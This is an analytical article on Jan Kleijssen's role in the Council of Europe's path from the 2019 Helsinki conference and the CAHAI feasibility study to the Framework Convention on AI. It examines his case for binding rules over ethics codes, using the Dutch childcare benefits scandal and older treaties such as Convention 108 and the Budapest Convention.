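# Jan Kleijssen and the Council of Europe's path to an AI treaty

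## Who is Jan Kleijssen, and how did he help put AI on the Council of Europe's agenda?

Jan Kleijssen is a Dutch lawyer who worked for the Council of Europe, the human-rights organisation in Strasbourg, from 1983 until he retired in February 2023. In his last post, as Director of Information Society and Action against Crime, he helped start the work that led to the Council's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council adopted the convention on 17 May 2024, and the news agency AFP, in a report published by Courthouse News, described it as the first legally binding international treaty on the use of AI. Kleijssen's involvement came mostly before he retired. As a civil servant, he proposed ideas, organised the work and argued for it, while governments made the decisions.

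The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union. The EU has 27 member states and can pass laws that apply in all of them, as it did with its AI Act. The Council of Europe, founded in 1949, is older and larger, with 46 members including Britain, Switzerland, Norway and Ukraine. (It had 47 until it expelled Russia in 2022.) It works through treaties, which it calls conventions, and cannot pass laws. A convention binds only the states that ratify it, or formally agree to be bound by it. The best known is the European Convention on Human Rights, which lets anyone in a member state take a complaint against a government to a court in Strasbourg. Thorbjørn Jagland, the Council's Secretary General at the time, counted more than 220 others in *Ready for future challenges* (2019).

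A new convention usually starts as a proposal, which may come from the secretariat (the permanent staff under the Secretary General) or the Parliamentary Assembly (made up of members of national parliaments). In his Leiden University lecture *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, Kleijssen (2023) said that about a third of all conventions began in the Assembly. The Committee of Ministers, which consists of the foreign ministers or their deputies, decides whether to take a proposal further. If it does, government delegates negotiate the text while the secretariat runs the meetings and prepares the papers. "Every word and every comma" is up for discussion, Kleijssen said in Tech For Good's *Human Rights In The Age Of AI*. The ministers then adopt the text, and each state decides whether to sign and ratify it. Officials like Kleijssen have no vote at any of these stages.

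### An insider's career

Kleijssen knew the stages of treaty-making unusually well. He began in 1983 as a lawyer at the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened complaints before they reached the court. In 1987 he moved to the staff of the Parliamentary Assembly, and from 1990 to 1999 he was secretary to its Political Affairs Committee, according to the biography in Justice Trends' *Justice and beyond*, a 2021 interview. Swiss Cyber Storm's *Jan Kleijssen* (2025) credits him with a major role there in the admission of new member states. He ran the Secretary General's private office from 1999 to 2004, returned to the Assembly as a director and adviser to its president, and in 2006 became Director of Standard-setting, the job closest to drafting new conventions and recommendations. By 2011, when he took up his last post, he had worked for the Assembly, where many treaties start,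 and for the Secretary General, who puts proposals to the ministers.

The last directorate had about 200 staff and covered freedom of expression, data protection, internet governance, cybercrime, terrorism, criminal law, prisons, corruption and money laundering. AI came to it largely through data protection, because data-protection law already partly covers systems that learn from personal data and then make decisions about people. In 2017 the Council was revising Convention 108, its 1981 data-protection treaty. The draft gave people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based only on automated processing, and a right to learn the reasoning behind such processing. The experts who oversee the treaty said in comments attached to the Council of Europe's *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights* (2017) that they planned to look more closely at AI in 2018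 and 2019.

Kleijssen cited the Council's Budapest Convention on cybercrime to explain why a regional body should take on AI. The convention had 65 ratifications by 2021, many from outside Europe, and he told Justice Trends that this made it a global standard.

### From Elsinore to Helsinki

In May 2018 the foreign ministers met at Elsinore in Denmark and committed themselves to further reform of the organisation. That same month Jagland put Kleijssen in charge of the reform proposals, which the ministers were to discuss a year later in Helsinki. The appointment, listed in his official CV (the Council of Europe's *Short Biography*), is probably the most useful single fact for judging his influence, because it gave him a hand in deciding which subjects reached the ministers.

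Kleijssen was already making the case for AI as one of the Council's major challenges. In his undated introduction to the Council's AI website, *How to regulate the development of artificial intelligence?*, he wrote that the Secretary General "will propose" a strategic agenda under the Elsinore reform process, with AI regulation among the major challenges up to 2028, so he must have written it before Jagland's report came out in April 2019. He argued that essential decisions should stay with humans because nobody checks whether the mathematical models are adequate or biased. Machine learning therefore needs clear limits, he wrote, beyond which the risks of discrimination, loss of privacy or manipulation of opinion become unacceptable. As a precedent, he pointed to the cloning of a sheep in 1996 and the Council's biomedicine convention, which opened for signature the next year. He credited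 the convention itself with the ban on human cloning, but the ban is in a protocol to it, as he correctly said elsewhere.

Finland held the rotating presidency of the Committee of Ministers from November 2018 to May 2019 and had made AI one of its priorities. It organised a conference with the secretariat in Helsinki on 26 and 27 February 2019. The Council of Europe announced beforehand that the conference would bring together some 300 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Jagland, the Secretary General, was one of the opening speakers. In his speech, *High level Conference* (2019), he reviewed the Council's work so far, including a December 2018 ethical charter on AI in the courts, and said that more was necessary. He wanted new thinking that included "the possibility of a binding Framework Convention". Jagland had therefore publicly named the form that the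 2024 treaty eventually took before Kleijssen gave his closing remarks.

Those remarks, *Governing the Game Changer* (2019), were more procedural. Kleijssen recalled that the participants had discussed whether ethical frameworks were enough, and that David Kaye, a UN special rapporteur, and some industry representatives had told them binding rules were necessary. Kleijssen then announced that the Council would examine existing rules for gaps, continue writing recommendations and guidelines for particular sectors, and "explore the feasibility of a legal instrument that sets a general framework" for AI. He added that the conference's conclusions would guide the ministers in May.

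The Council of Europe's conclusions, *Governing the Game Changer* (2019), are much more cautious. Their twelve points cover risk assessment, oversight, remedies and the continuing force of existing human-rights treaties, but none mentions a new treaty. The last is only a request that the Council look for gaps and "assess the need for further measures". The push for a legal instrument came at least as much from the two officials on the platform as from the conference's conclusions.

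Two months later Jagland published his report for the ministers, which again stated the idea firmly. He wrote that they should "explore the feasibility of a new legal instrument setting a framework" for the development, design and application of AI, which is nearly identical to Kleijssen's sentence from February. Both men also asked for a "strategic, transversal" approach, a phrase Jagland had used on the opening day in Helsinki. Somebody in the secretariat was evidently reusing a text. Kleijssen is the obvious candidate, since his directorate was responsible for AI and he was leading the work on the reform proposals, but staff in such an organisation draft for one another all the time, so the shared wording doesn't show who wrote it first.

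The foreign ministers met in Helsinki on 17 May 2019. Their decision, the Council of Europe's *A shared responsibility for democratic security in Europe* (2019), refers back to Elsinore and takes Jagland's report into account. On AI, they told their deputies to examine the feasibility and possible elements of "a legal framework", after consulting a wide range of interested parties. This loosened the language from an instrument, which is a particular document, to a framework, which could be a treaty, a set of recommendations or a mixture. They also agreed to go on developing recommendations, guidelines and codes of conduct, with "other instruments" only "if required". Still, they had agreed to study the question Kleijssen and Jagland wanted studied.

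### The committee

On 11 September 2019 the ministers' deputies created the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence, or CAHAI. Its terms of reference, the Council of Europe's *Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2019), repeat the May decision almost word for word. The committee was to study whether a legal framework covering how AI is designed, developed and used was feasible, and what it might contain. It was to work from "broad multi-stakeholder consultations" and the Council's standards on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It had until 31 December 2021, with a progress report due by 31 May 2020. The mandate does not contain the words "treaty" or "binding", and it did not authorise CAHAI to negotiate a legal framework.

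Each member state had one vote. The EU, the observer states (Canada, the Holy See, Japan, Mexico and the United States), other international organisations, the Council's own bodies, internet companies and civil society groups could take part without voting. The 2020 budget was small, with about €114,000 for meetings and one and a half staff posts for the secretariat, which Kleijssen's directorate supplied. He told Justice Trends that he was responsible for the "organisation and management" of the committee.

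CAHAI first met in Strasbourg from 18 to 20 November 2019. Kleijssen and another director, Claudia Luciani, chaired the opening hours. On the first afternoon, the states' delegates formally took charge of the committee. They elected Gregor Strojin of Slovenia chair and Peggy Valcke of Belgium his deputy, and Strojin ran the meeting from then on, according to the Council of Europe's *Abriged Meeting Report* (2019). They also elected a steering group, the Bureau, with members from Estonia, Italy, France, Switzerland and Germany.

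The secretariat could still shape what the delegates heard. One of the first speakers was Catelijne Muller, president of ALLAI, a Dutch foundation for responsible AI. She began by thanking Kleijssen for the invitation, according to ALLAI's *Catelijne Muller opens first meeting of CAHAI at the Council of Europe*. Muller told the delegates that AI had effects well beyond ethics, and cited a 14-year-old Black girl in the United States whom a biased system had flagged as likely to reoffend and who spent three nights in jail. She said the delegates' job was to make sure existing rights held up, to repair them where they did not work for AI, and to ask whether anyone wanted each technology in the first place.

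The agenda also had an item, phrased as a question, on moving from soft law (guidelines and ethics codes without legal force) to a binding framework. The delegates did not settle the question. They agreed that the most suitable kind of framework needed further thought, and told the Bureau to start by mapping the existing rules and the risks, with the secretariat's help.

### How much of the credit is his?

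In the Leiden lecture, Kleijssen said that as the risks became clear, "I pushed hard for the Council also to address AI governance." A summary of a later talk, Swiss Cyber Storm's *AI and Human Rights* (2025), has nearly the same sentence, but its subject is the Council, which "gradually began to address AI governance". In November 2019, a week after the first CAHAI meeting, he explained the committee's origin to the Internet Governance Forum without mentioning himself. He credited the Helsinki conference and the agreement of 47 governments, according to Digital Watch's *Human rights & AI wrongs* (2019). The difference does not prove much either way, since a serving official would naturally give that account and a retired one can be franker.

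Others have claimed more for him than he did. A press release from ALLAI (2023) called him "the driving force" behind the treaty, but it was announcing that he had joined ALLAI's advisory board, and ALLAI was itself an observer in the negotiations. The release also credited him with the establishment of the Istanbul Convention on violence against women, which governments also negotiated. This suggests that it was generous in crediting him. Leiden University's *Jan Kleijssen to deliver Hans Franken Lecture 2023* (2023) uses the same phrase, but it was publicity for his lecture, published three months later in almost the same words, and should not count as independent evidence.

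The Parliamentary Assembly has the clearest claim to have first put AI on the Council of Europe's agenda. In April 2017, two years before the Helsinki meetings, it adopted *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights*. It wanted guidelines to keep humans accountable for what AI systems do, common standards for courts that use AI, and a right to refuse profiling. It also called for work with the EU and UNESCO towards "a consistent legal framework" at international level. That October, the Council of Europe's ministers replied that they broadly agreed, listed the work already under way on data protection and bioethics, and proposed no new instrument on AI. The Assembly later explicitly demanded a legally binding instrument, as Digital Watch's *Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly calls for legally binding instrument* reports, but by then CAHAI was well into its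 work.

The ministers did not take up the subject in October 2017 but did in May 2019, so the question of who deserves credit centers on the nineteen months between. Kleijssen was appointed to the reform work during that period. The Cambridge Analytica scandal over the use of Facebook data in elections also happened then, and Jagland cited it in both his speech and his report. Finland, which held the presidency, chose AI as a priority and co-hosted the conference. Without a willing presidency, the proposal might have received much less attention. Dunja Mijatović, the Council's Commissioner for Human Rights, was a keynote speaker at the conference. The Council of Europe's *Unboxing artificial intelligence* (2019), which she published on 14 May 2019, three days before the ministers met, set out ten steps for national authorities. France, which held the presidency after Finland, backed the creation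 of CAHAI, and Strojin thanked it for that at the first meeting.

The Council would very likely have done something about AI without Kleijssen, since many people were pushing for it and the Council was already producing charters and declarations on the subject. He can more plausibly claim a large share in shaping the form the work took. The conference conclusions would have supported another round of guidelines, but the ministers instead received a request to study a legal instrument. Its wording was close to his, and it came through a reform process he was running. Jagland still had to endorse the request, and 47 governments had to accept it.

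## Why did Kleijssen want binding law and not ethics codes?

AI already had many ethics codes when CAHAI began its work. A Council of Europe representative told a European Parliament committee in February 2020 that the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency had counted more than 260 non-binding texts on AI since 2016. The Council of Europe itself had about 42 recommendations, guidelines and studies that touched on AI. In the speech, *Artificial Intelligence in Criminal Law* (2020), the representative still called for a binding framework convention, open to states outside Europe.

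Kleijssen thought ethics codes had some use. In July 2020 he asked for a "preferably binding" legal framework that would also draw on existing ethical guidelines, according to the Council of Europe (2020). He told Tech For Good that ethical frameworks help lawmakers work out what to regulate. But he objected that they put no obligation on governments, and that "we cannot go to court and invoke an ethical standard". His objection amounts to a test of whether a rule gives someone harmed by an AI system a remedy that a court has to enforce. A law passes this test if it lets people demand the reasons for a decision and have a judge overturn it, but even a well-written code fails if it only asks a tax office to treat people fairly.

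One difficulty is that soft law sometimes becomes binding. Kleijssen told Justice Trends that many member states had made the European Prison Rules binding, although the rules are only a recommendation. Burri argues in *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence* that "fuzzy ethics" are passing into domestic law in much the same way and sidelining international law. In his Leiden lecture, for example, Kleijssen described the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines as the basis for its proposed AI Act.

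He could answer that a legislature had to step in each time, and that until it did, an injured person had no law to rely on in court. That seems right, but it supports legislation in general. A national or EU law can provide a remedy as well as a treaty can, and often better, because a treaty binds states, and in many countries nobody can rely on one in court until parliament has turned it into national law.

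### The Dutch benefits scandal

Kleijssen's main example came from his own country. The Dutch tax authority paid parents an advance towards childcare costs and checked later whether they were entitled to it. In 2021 the speaker of the Dutch parliament asked the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's panel of constitutional lawyers, how the scheme had come to harm so many families. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) explains that a computer system introduced in 2011 gave applications a risk classification. The model was trained on correct and incorrect past applications, and it picked out suspect ones for closer checks. Citizenship was one of its many indicators. In July 2020 the Dutch data-protection authority found that using citizenship this way was discriminatory and broke the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law.

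The model affected whom officials checked, but the consequences depended on a 2005 law and how officials read it. Under the law, a parent owed "the entire amount of the recovery", and the tax authority took an all-or-nothing approach. Parents who could not prove they had paid their own share of the costs, or whose figures differed slightly from the estimate, had to return the whole year's allowance, even if they had acted in good faith. The demands could go back five years, and some families had received about €30,000 a year. Kleijssen gave Tech For Good the example of a single mother of three with €1,000 a month who had to pay back €100,000 within six months.

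The authority became harsher after 2013, when it emerged that a criminal ring had been claiming housing and healthcare subsidies for people who did not live in the country. A new anti-fraud team assumed that 80% of recipients were "bad". It stopped the allowances of whole groups of parents while investigating one childminding centre, where it eventually found no fraud. Between 2012 and 2019 officials labelled some 25,000 to 35,000 people as malicious or grossly negligent, and in 94% of cases the label was unjustified. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

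In EuroDIG's *Keynote 02 2022* (2022), a talk to a European forum on internet governance, Kleijssen said that judges dismissed the victims' cases because they wrongly considered the AI system objective and impartial. The Venice Commission attributed the failure to how judges read the law. Some parents won in the lower courts, but the highest administrative court overruled those decisions. It held that the childcare law left no room to ask whether a repayment was proportionate, and that the European Convention on Human Rights' protection of property did not cover an advance that the state might reclaim. The court did not reverse its position on proportionality until October 2019.

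The parents had a good deal of binding law to rely on. Dutch administrative law had a general rule on proportionality, the Netherlands had ratified a treaty ban on discrimination by public authorities, and the GDPR applied from 2018. Dutch courts can also set aside a national law that conflicts with the European Convention. But for years the highest court read the parents' rights too narrowly to help them. This complicates Kleijssen's argument to Tech For Good that, because ethical standards were not binding, "individual citizens had nothing to rely on". A binding rule is necessary for a remedy but doesn't guarantee one.

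Still, the scandal partly supports his case. The data-protection authority could find the use of nationality unlawful because there was a law to apply. With only an ethics code, it could have done little more than criticise. Parents also struggled to get any explanation from the tax authority. Kleijssen wanted governments to test their systems, check the data for bias, tell people when they are dealing with AI and let them appeal to a human being. Such rules might well have exposed the selection of foreign parents much earlier, though they would not have changed the all-or-nothing demands.

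He was inconsistent about how much of the harm came from the algorithm. At EuroDIG he said that the affair "originated in the use of" an AI system, but he told Tech For Good that poor AI governance was one of several factors. The second version fits the evidence much better. The Venice Commission wrote that one could see the law's lack of discretion as the root cause, and that the tax authority had made things worse by choosing a harsh interpretation. A government lawyer had advised the authority in 2009 to assess each case individually, but it did not. On AI, the Commission concluded that "discriminatory practices were systematised through algorithms". That is a serious finding, but it is about who came under suspicion. The Commission also said that it could not establish causal links between particular facts and failings, and Verfassungsblog's *Grinding the Orange Axe* (2021) criticised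 the opinion as evasive.

Kleijssen often added that, according to the Venice Commission, the same thing could happen in other countries. The Commission did say so, but its two main examples have little to do with AI, and its account of them mentions no algorithm. In Norway, officials misapplied benefit rules for years, and some people went to prison for fraud they had not committed. In Ireland, the state unlawfully charged fees to elderly people in care for almost three decades. The Commission blamed rigid laws, weak oversight and too much faith in the existing legal position.

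His figures also changed from one talk to the next and need correcting. In Tech For Good he spoke of more than 1,000 children taken from their parents, and the article put the number of families at over 20,000. At EuroDIG he cited 26,000 families and 1,600 children, and in Leiden up to 35,000 people and some 3,000 children. The 35,000 is the top of the range for people labelled malicious or grossly negligent, and the official number of victims is higher. By 31 December 2025 the authorities had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, out of 69,577 applicants, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), a progress report on the compensation scheme.

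Even that number is disputed. The newspaper NRC reported in 2026 that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. State secretary Sandra Palmen called this incorrect and incomplete in the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament. She argued that the tax authority's records show only that it sent a standard letter, and that this doesn't establish whether it treated a parent unfairly. She also refused to reopen the assessments, so a firmer number is unlikely.

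The official count of children placed outside the home rose as more parents came forward. It was 1,115 for 2015 to 2020, 1,675 with 2021 included, and 2,090 with the first half of 2022. Kleijssen's first two figures roughly followed this count, but his 3,000 is well above it. He also told EuroDIG that none of the 1,600 had returned, which was wrong, or at least unsupported by the official data, which showed only 555 placements still running at the end of 2021.

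These counts don't show why the children were removed. In *Erfenis van onrecht* (2025), a Dutch commission of inquiry, the Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen, concluded that in almost all the families it spoke to, the scandal had damaged home life so badly that it eventually led to a child's removal. Many of these families had lived quietly before the debts. The commission spoke only to families who agreed to talk, so the share among all 2,090 children could be lower.

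### Would binding rules slow innovation?

Kleijssen also had to answer the worry that regulation would hold back European companies. He told Tech For Good that justice ministries leaned towards common rules, while some economics ministries feared falling behind the United States and China.

At EuroDIG he replied by pointing to the pharmaceutical industry, which is among the most tightly regulated and yet produced COVID vaccines in record time. The example shows that strict rules and fast innovation can coexist, but not what the rules cost or how many products they delay in an ordinary year. The vaccines also had exceptional public funding, and regulators gave them priority. A medicine has a defined use that a trial can test before it goes on sale, which is harder to arrange for an AI system with many possible uses.

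He also replied that common rules increase public trust and create a level playing field, because a careful company no longer has to compete with a careless one. The level playing field argument is reasonable for firms under the same rules, but it is a fairly weak answer to the economics ministries, which were worried about the United States and China. A treaty would bind those countries only if they chose to join, and China did not take part in the talks. Kleijssen added that the companies in the talks were very much in favour of good regulation. This is not surprising, since they had chosen to take part and hardly anyone opposes regulation described as good.

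The debate is now about existing laws. On 6 and 7 November 2025 Michael O'Flaherty, the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights, consulted civil society organisations about AI. In notes the Council published in March 2026, he warned of a significant push to roll back regulation in the name of competitiveness. "Simplification must not mean the removal of safeguards", he said. Participants described a surge in lobbying by technology companies while civil society groups were losing funding. O'Flaherty asked for consistent enforcement of the GDPR, the EU's Digital Services Act and the AI Act, and for enough money for the authorities that oversee them.

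He had consulted civil society, so his notes are not a neutral assessment of what the rules cost business. They do point to two problems that Kleijssen's contrast between codes and laws leaves out. A legislature can weaken a binding law, and a regulator without staff can't enforce it. A treaty may be a little more durable, because no government can rewrite it alone, though any government can withdraw.

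### The older treaties

Kleijssen's case also rested on how well the Council's earlier treaties on technology had done.

Convention 108, the data-protection treaty of 1981, requires each party to put basic rules into its own law. Anyone who keeps personal data in a computer system must obtain it fairly, store it for a specified purpose, keep it accurate and secure, and not hold it in identifiable form for longer than necessary. People have a right to find out what an organisation holds on them and to have mistakes corrected, and they must have a remedy if it refuses. Kleijssen told EuroDIG that most countries had no data-protection law at all when the convention appeared. States outside Europe can join at the invitation of the Committee of Ministers. Uruguay was the first to do so, in 2013, 32 years after the convention appeared. By 2025 the convention had 55 parties, according to Swiss Cyber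 Storm.

The Budapest Convention of 2001 is mainly a tool for police and prosecutors. Parties must criminalize hacking, computer fraud, child pornography and some copyright infringement, among other acts. They must also give investigators powers to preserve, search and seize electronic evidence, and must help each other obtain it. The United States, Canada and Japan took part in the drafting and could sign from the start, while other non-European states need an invitation. Nigeria and Brazil joined at the end of 2022. In *The first international treaty on AI governance*, the former Canadian diplomat Paul Meyer put the number of parties at 76 in December 2024.

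Of these two treaties, only Convention 108 meets Kleijssen's own test of offering injured people a remedy. The Budapest Convention, his best example of a treaty with global reach, helps the police catch hackers but doesn't give victims a claim against anyone.

He also overstated Budapest's uniqueness. He told Justice Trends in 2021, and said again in Leiden in 2023, that it was the only cybercrime treaty in the world. But former Soviet states had signed a regional agreement on computer crime in June 2001, months before Budapest opened for signature. Arab states signed one in 2010, and the African Union adopted a convention on cybersecurity and data protection in 2014. His more careful claim at EuroDIG, that Budapest was the only instrument "on a global level", was fair in 2022. On 24 December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a convention against cybercrime, which takes effect once 40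 states have ratified it. The summary of Kleijssen's 2025 talk at Swiss Cyber Storm still calls Budapest the only international treaty on the subject.

The mistake matters because states' unequal standing in the drafting of Budapest eventually led to the new negotiations at the UN. Meyer argues that states generally want a say in writing the treaties they are to join, and many had no part in writing Budapest. China, Russia, India, Indonesia and Egypt all stayed out of it. Meyer sees a risk that an AI treaty from Strasbourg will meet the same resistance. Kleijssen could fairly reply that the UN's drafters borrowed heavily from Budapest, so the Council still shaped the UN treaty.

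Kleijssen uses the ban on human cloning as his example of how quickly binding law can be made. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, and the protocol containing the ban opened for signature in January 1998. That was quick, but the drafters could attach the protocol to the biomedicine convention, which the Committee of Ministers had adopted in November 1996. The public had not yet heard of Dolly at that point, so Kleijssen was mistaken to present the convention itself as a response to her. The protocol also bans a single act that hardly any government or company wanted to defend, whereas AI was already in use in tax offices, courts and recruitment when the Council took it up.

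The comparison with AI partly holds. Convention 108 shows that a treaty can come before most national laws and influence them. Both it and the Budapest Convention have attracted countries outside Europe, and both allow later additions. Kleijssen called such treaties "living instruments" and cited a new protocol to Budapest that lets investigators request some data directly from companies abroad. He told Tech For Good that the usual route through governments took about six months, by which time the evidence had often gone.

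The comparison is weaker on what the treaties require of their members. A state can check fairly easily whether it has made hacking a crime or given people access to their data. The general AI framework Kleijssen proposed in Helsinki would leave each government much more room to decide what it had promised. That is hard to reconcile with his remedy test, because a judge needs a fairly precise rule to enforce.

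The older treaties also gave governments something in return. A prosecutor in Brazil may need evidence from a server in California, and the Budapest Convention helps to get it. Convention 108 limits how far its parties can obstruct data flows between them. A treaty on AI and human rights mostly restricts what a government may do to its own population and offers much less in exchange. The United States, home to many of the largest technology companies, ratified the Budapest Convention in 2006 but has never joined Convention 108.

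## How did a feasibility study become a treaty negotiation?

Only member states could vote in CAHAI, but observer states and outside groups could speak, submit written comments and join working groups, according to Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025). Israel took part at its own request, Kleijssen told Justice Trends. Russia was still a member, and its delegates attended the online meeting in July 2020, according to Justicia's *Council of Europe starts work on legally-binding AI treaty* (2020). At EuroDIG, Kleijssen also mentioned NGOs, youth organisations and about 26 technology companies and business associations.

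Much of the drafting took place in smaller groups, where having a vote mattered less, so campaigners could work on a text that only governments could adopt. The group that ran CAHAI's consultations had 13 government representatives and 10 participants and observers, according to the Council of Europe. Eleftherios Chelioudakis, of the Greek digital-rights organisation Homo Digitalis, spent four months helping to write the feasibility study (Homo Digitalis, 2020).

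Kleijssen's directorate served as the secretariat and analysed the replies to CAHAI's first online consultation. The committee also drew on background papers by outside experts. Catelijne Muller of ALLAI, whom Kleijssen had invited to speak at the first meeting, wrote the paper on human rights, which the feasibility study cites repeatedly. The secretariat's best chance to influence the substance was probably in choosing whom the delegates heard, but the delegates were free to ignore the advice.

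The companies had their seats through a partnership agreement with the Council of Europe. Others have credited Kleijssen with starting the scheme, though at EuroDIG he said only that the Council had established it. The Council has kept up these contacts since he left. In October 2025 Hanne Juncher, its Director of Security, Integrity and Rule of Law, gave a speech on what it now calls "Digital Partnerships". A year later the Council and Microsoft signed an agreement in Strasbourg (Daws, 2026), which the Council described as a framework for cooperation to promote human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2026).

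The arrangement was useful because companies knew things about AI systems that justice ministries did not. It also carried a risk. CAHAI itself noted in the feasibility study that the people who sell a technology and the people it may harm do not always want the same thing, and that companies can use self-regulation to avoid mandatory rules.

### The feasibility study

CAHAI adopted the study at an online meeting of more than 200 people from 15 to 17 December 2020, according to the Council of Europe's *The feasibility study on AI legal framework adopted by the CAHAI*. The Council of Europe's 56-page *Feasibility Study* (2020) reviews how AI might affect human rights, what existing law covers and what form new rules could take.

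The committee went through the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights and the European Social Charter, the Council's treaty on social and economic rights. It began with liberty and fair trials. Some tools that predict whether a suspect will reoffend rely on characteristics the suspect shares with others, such as address, debts or nationality. If nobody can explain the result, the defence can't challenge it properly. On privacy and free assembly, the committee was concerned that people might stay away from demonstrations if cameras could identify them by face or gait. It also noted that employers can use AI to set pay, decide whom to hire or fire, and detect attempts to form a union.

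Many of these problems exist without AI, and the committee acknowledged that AI can also help uncover human bias. But it argued that scale matters, because a system with an error rate close to zero can still harm thousands of people if officials apply it to millions.

The committee wrote that there was "no legal vacuum". Existing human-rights treaties apply to AI, but their wording is general, and judges may disagree about what it means for a particular system. The European Court of Human Rights had not yet decided a case specifically about AI, and the committee knew of none pending. It suggested spelling out, for example, that the right to a fair trial includes a right to examine and challenge evidence produced by an AI system.

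The committee also found principles that no treaty fully secured, among them human oversight, technical robustness and explanations that a person can understand. The 2018 update of Convention 108, which had not yet come into force, gives people some protection against automated decisions. But it covers only personal data, and only decisions that a machine takes alone, so it might not apply if an official spent a few seconds approving the computer's answer. In the Dutch benefits scandal, the model selected parents for checks by officials, so this protection would probably have done little for them.

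Discrimination law had a different gap. It protects people on grounds such as sex or ethnicity, but an AI system may treat people unfairly by sorting them into new categories that match none of these. Someone whose own rights were violated could go to court, but there was much less anyone could do about damage to an election or public debate.

Two consultants had reviewed 116 soft-law documents on ethical AI for the committee. The documents agreed on general principles but differed sharply over what to do in practice. Transparency was the most common principle, yet it was unclear whether it meant publishing the source code, opening the training data to inspection or something else. Only slightly more than half of the documents mentioned respect for human rights. The disagreement over practice is better evidence against relying on codes than the number of codes is, because it suggests that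 two organisations could both promise transparency and do quite different things.

### Which kind of treaty?

The committee then compared ways of filling the gaps. One was to amend existing treaties. A protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights would be the strongest possible commitment but a poor place for detailed requirements, and the Strasbourg court already had too many cases. If Convention 108 were extended, national data-protection authorities could enforce the new rules. But the convention deals with personal data and individuals, and governments had only just finished revising it.

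Another option was a new treaty, either an ordinary convention or a framework convention. Both are binding, but an ordinary convention typically creates specific rights and obligations, while a framework convention sets out broad principles and leaves each state to decide how to carry them out. The committee acknowledged that ratifying a framework convention would not be enough to let people invoke its rights, because each state would first have to pass its own legislation.

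A framework convention obliges governments to act, but by itself it doesn't provide the remedy in court that Kleijssen found missing in ethics codes. This is a serious problem for his argument. Yet he had proposed a general framework in Helsinki, and the Council eventually adopted one.

The committee considered the weaker form, a framework convention, because it feared that governments would refuse to sign a very detailed treaty, or that rigid rules would hold back useful research. A framework convention would let governments agree on principles first and add protocols later, as they had when they added a ban on human cloning to the biomedicine convention. But states ratify each protocol separately, and nobody can force them to do so.

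The last option was to rely on recommendations, guidelines and certification schemes. These are quick to adopt and easy to change, but the committee thought them insufficient on their own because they can't be enforced effectively.

The feasibility study recommended a combination of binding and non-binding instruments, with "a convention or framework convention" at the centre and separate rules for particular sectors. Regulation would depend on the risk in each context, so that harmless systems would face no extra rules. The study also recommended that governments consider a ban or moratorium where no safeguard would be adequate. Its examples were mass surveillance by remote biometric recognition, social scoring and covert manipulation, although it allowed exceptional uses under strict legal conditions.

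The committee did not choose between the two kinds of treaty, so Hoxtell goes further than the text in writing that the study made the case for a new framework convention. The committee asked the ministers only to let CAHAI work out the elements of a legal framework that "could include" a binding instrument. Kleijssen told Justice Trends that the member states had approved the study unanimously. That was an achievement among 47 governments, but they had agreed only that existing rules were inadequate and had not yet committed themselves to a treaty.

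### The consultation and the elements

In spring 2021 CAHAI asked the public what a legal framework should contain. Kleijssen hoped the framework would become a global standard, but 234 of the 260 responses came from organisations and institutions based in Europe, according to *AI policy, message delivered* (2021) by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil-society group that took part in the talks. The other 26 came from places as far apart as Kenya, Chile and Hong Kong.

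Most respondents supported a binding instrument. Hoxtell reports that they disagreed about whether it should regulate private companies directly, and about how strong the monitoring and enforcement should be. Some, particularly companies and technical experts, worried that rigid or uniform rules would stifle innovation or soon be out of date. Others preferred a sector-by-sector approach, or thought that voluntary self-regulation could complement or even replace binding rules. The respondents had chosen to take part, so the result shows what interested organisations wanted but is weak evidence of public opinion. According to the Council of Europe, CAHAI told its working groups in July to take the answers into account.

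Governments were also divided internally, with justice ministries keener on common rules than economics ministries. Kleijssen told Tech For Good that most member states had no settled position on AI. According to the same article, CAHAI's members eventually accepted the need for a binding framework. But Kleijssen admitted to EuroDIG in June 2022 that "a bit of a concern" about innovation remained. The economics ministries seem to have won a concession in return for their agreement, since the committee had written in the feasibility study that no binding text should be "overly prescriptive" and that beneficial innovation should flourish.

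CAHAI finished its work with the Council of Europe paper *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence*, dated 3 December 2021. Tech For Good reported that it proposed a method for sorting AI systems into classes such as low, high and unacceptable risk. The rules would apply to the design, development and use of AI by public bodies and private companies, and countries outside the Council could join. Kleijssen told EuroDIG that the elements included transparency, explainability, meaningful human oversight and remedies, and that people should know when they are dealing with a bot.

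These elements match what he said had been missing in the Netherlands, but they were not yet treaty obligations. The paper outlined what could go into "legally binding or non-legally binding instruments", according to the Council of Europe's *The CAHAI held its 6th and final plenary meeting* (2021). Kleijssen compared it to a list of ingredients for a dish that the governments still had to cook. ECNL objected that the paper left out national security and military uses, as *The Council of Europe’s recommendation for a legal framework on AI* reports.

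### From CAHAI to the CAI

The final paper was on the ministers' agenda for 16 February 2022, but they had already approved a successor committee, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), in 2021, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*. CAHAI had studied a legal framework. The CAI, which had much the same structure, was to draw up a "legal instrument" based on the Council's standards and "conducive to innovation".

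The CAI began work in April 2022. According to van der Hoeven, in *Inaugural meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*, its first meeting opened with a public event under the Italian presidency of the Committee of Ministers, and the speakers included ALLAI co-founder Virginia Dignum.

Hoxtell writes that everyone knew from the start that the result would be binding. Kleijssen was a little more careful in June 2022. He told EuroDIG that virtually all member states now favoured a treaty, but said he still very much hoped for a binding instrument.

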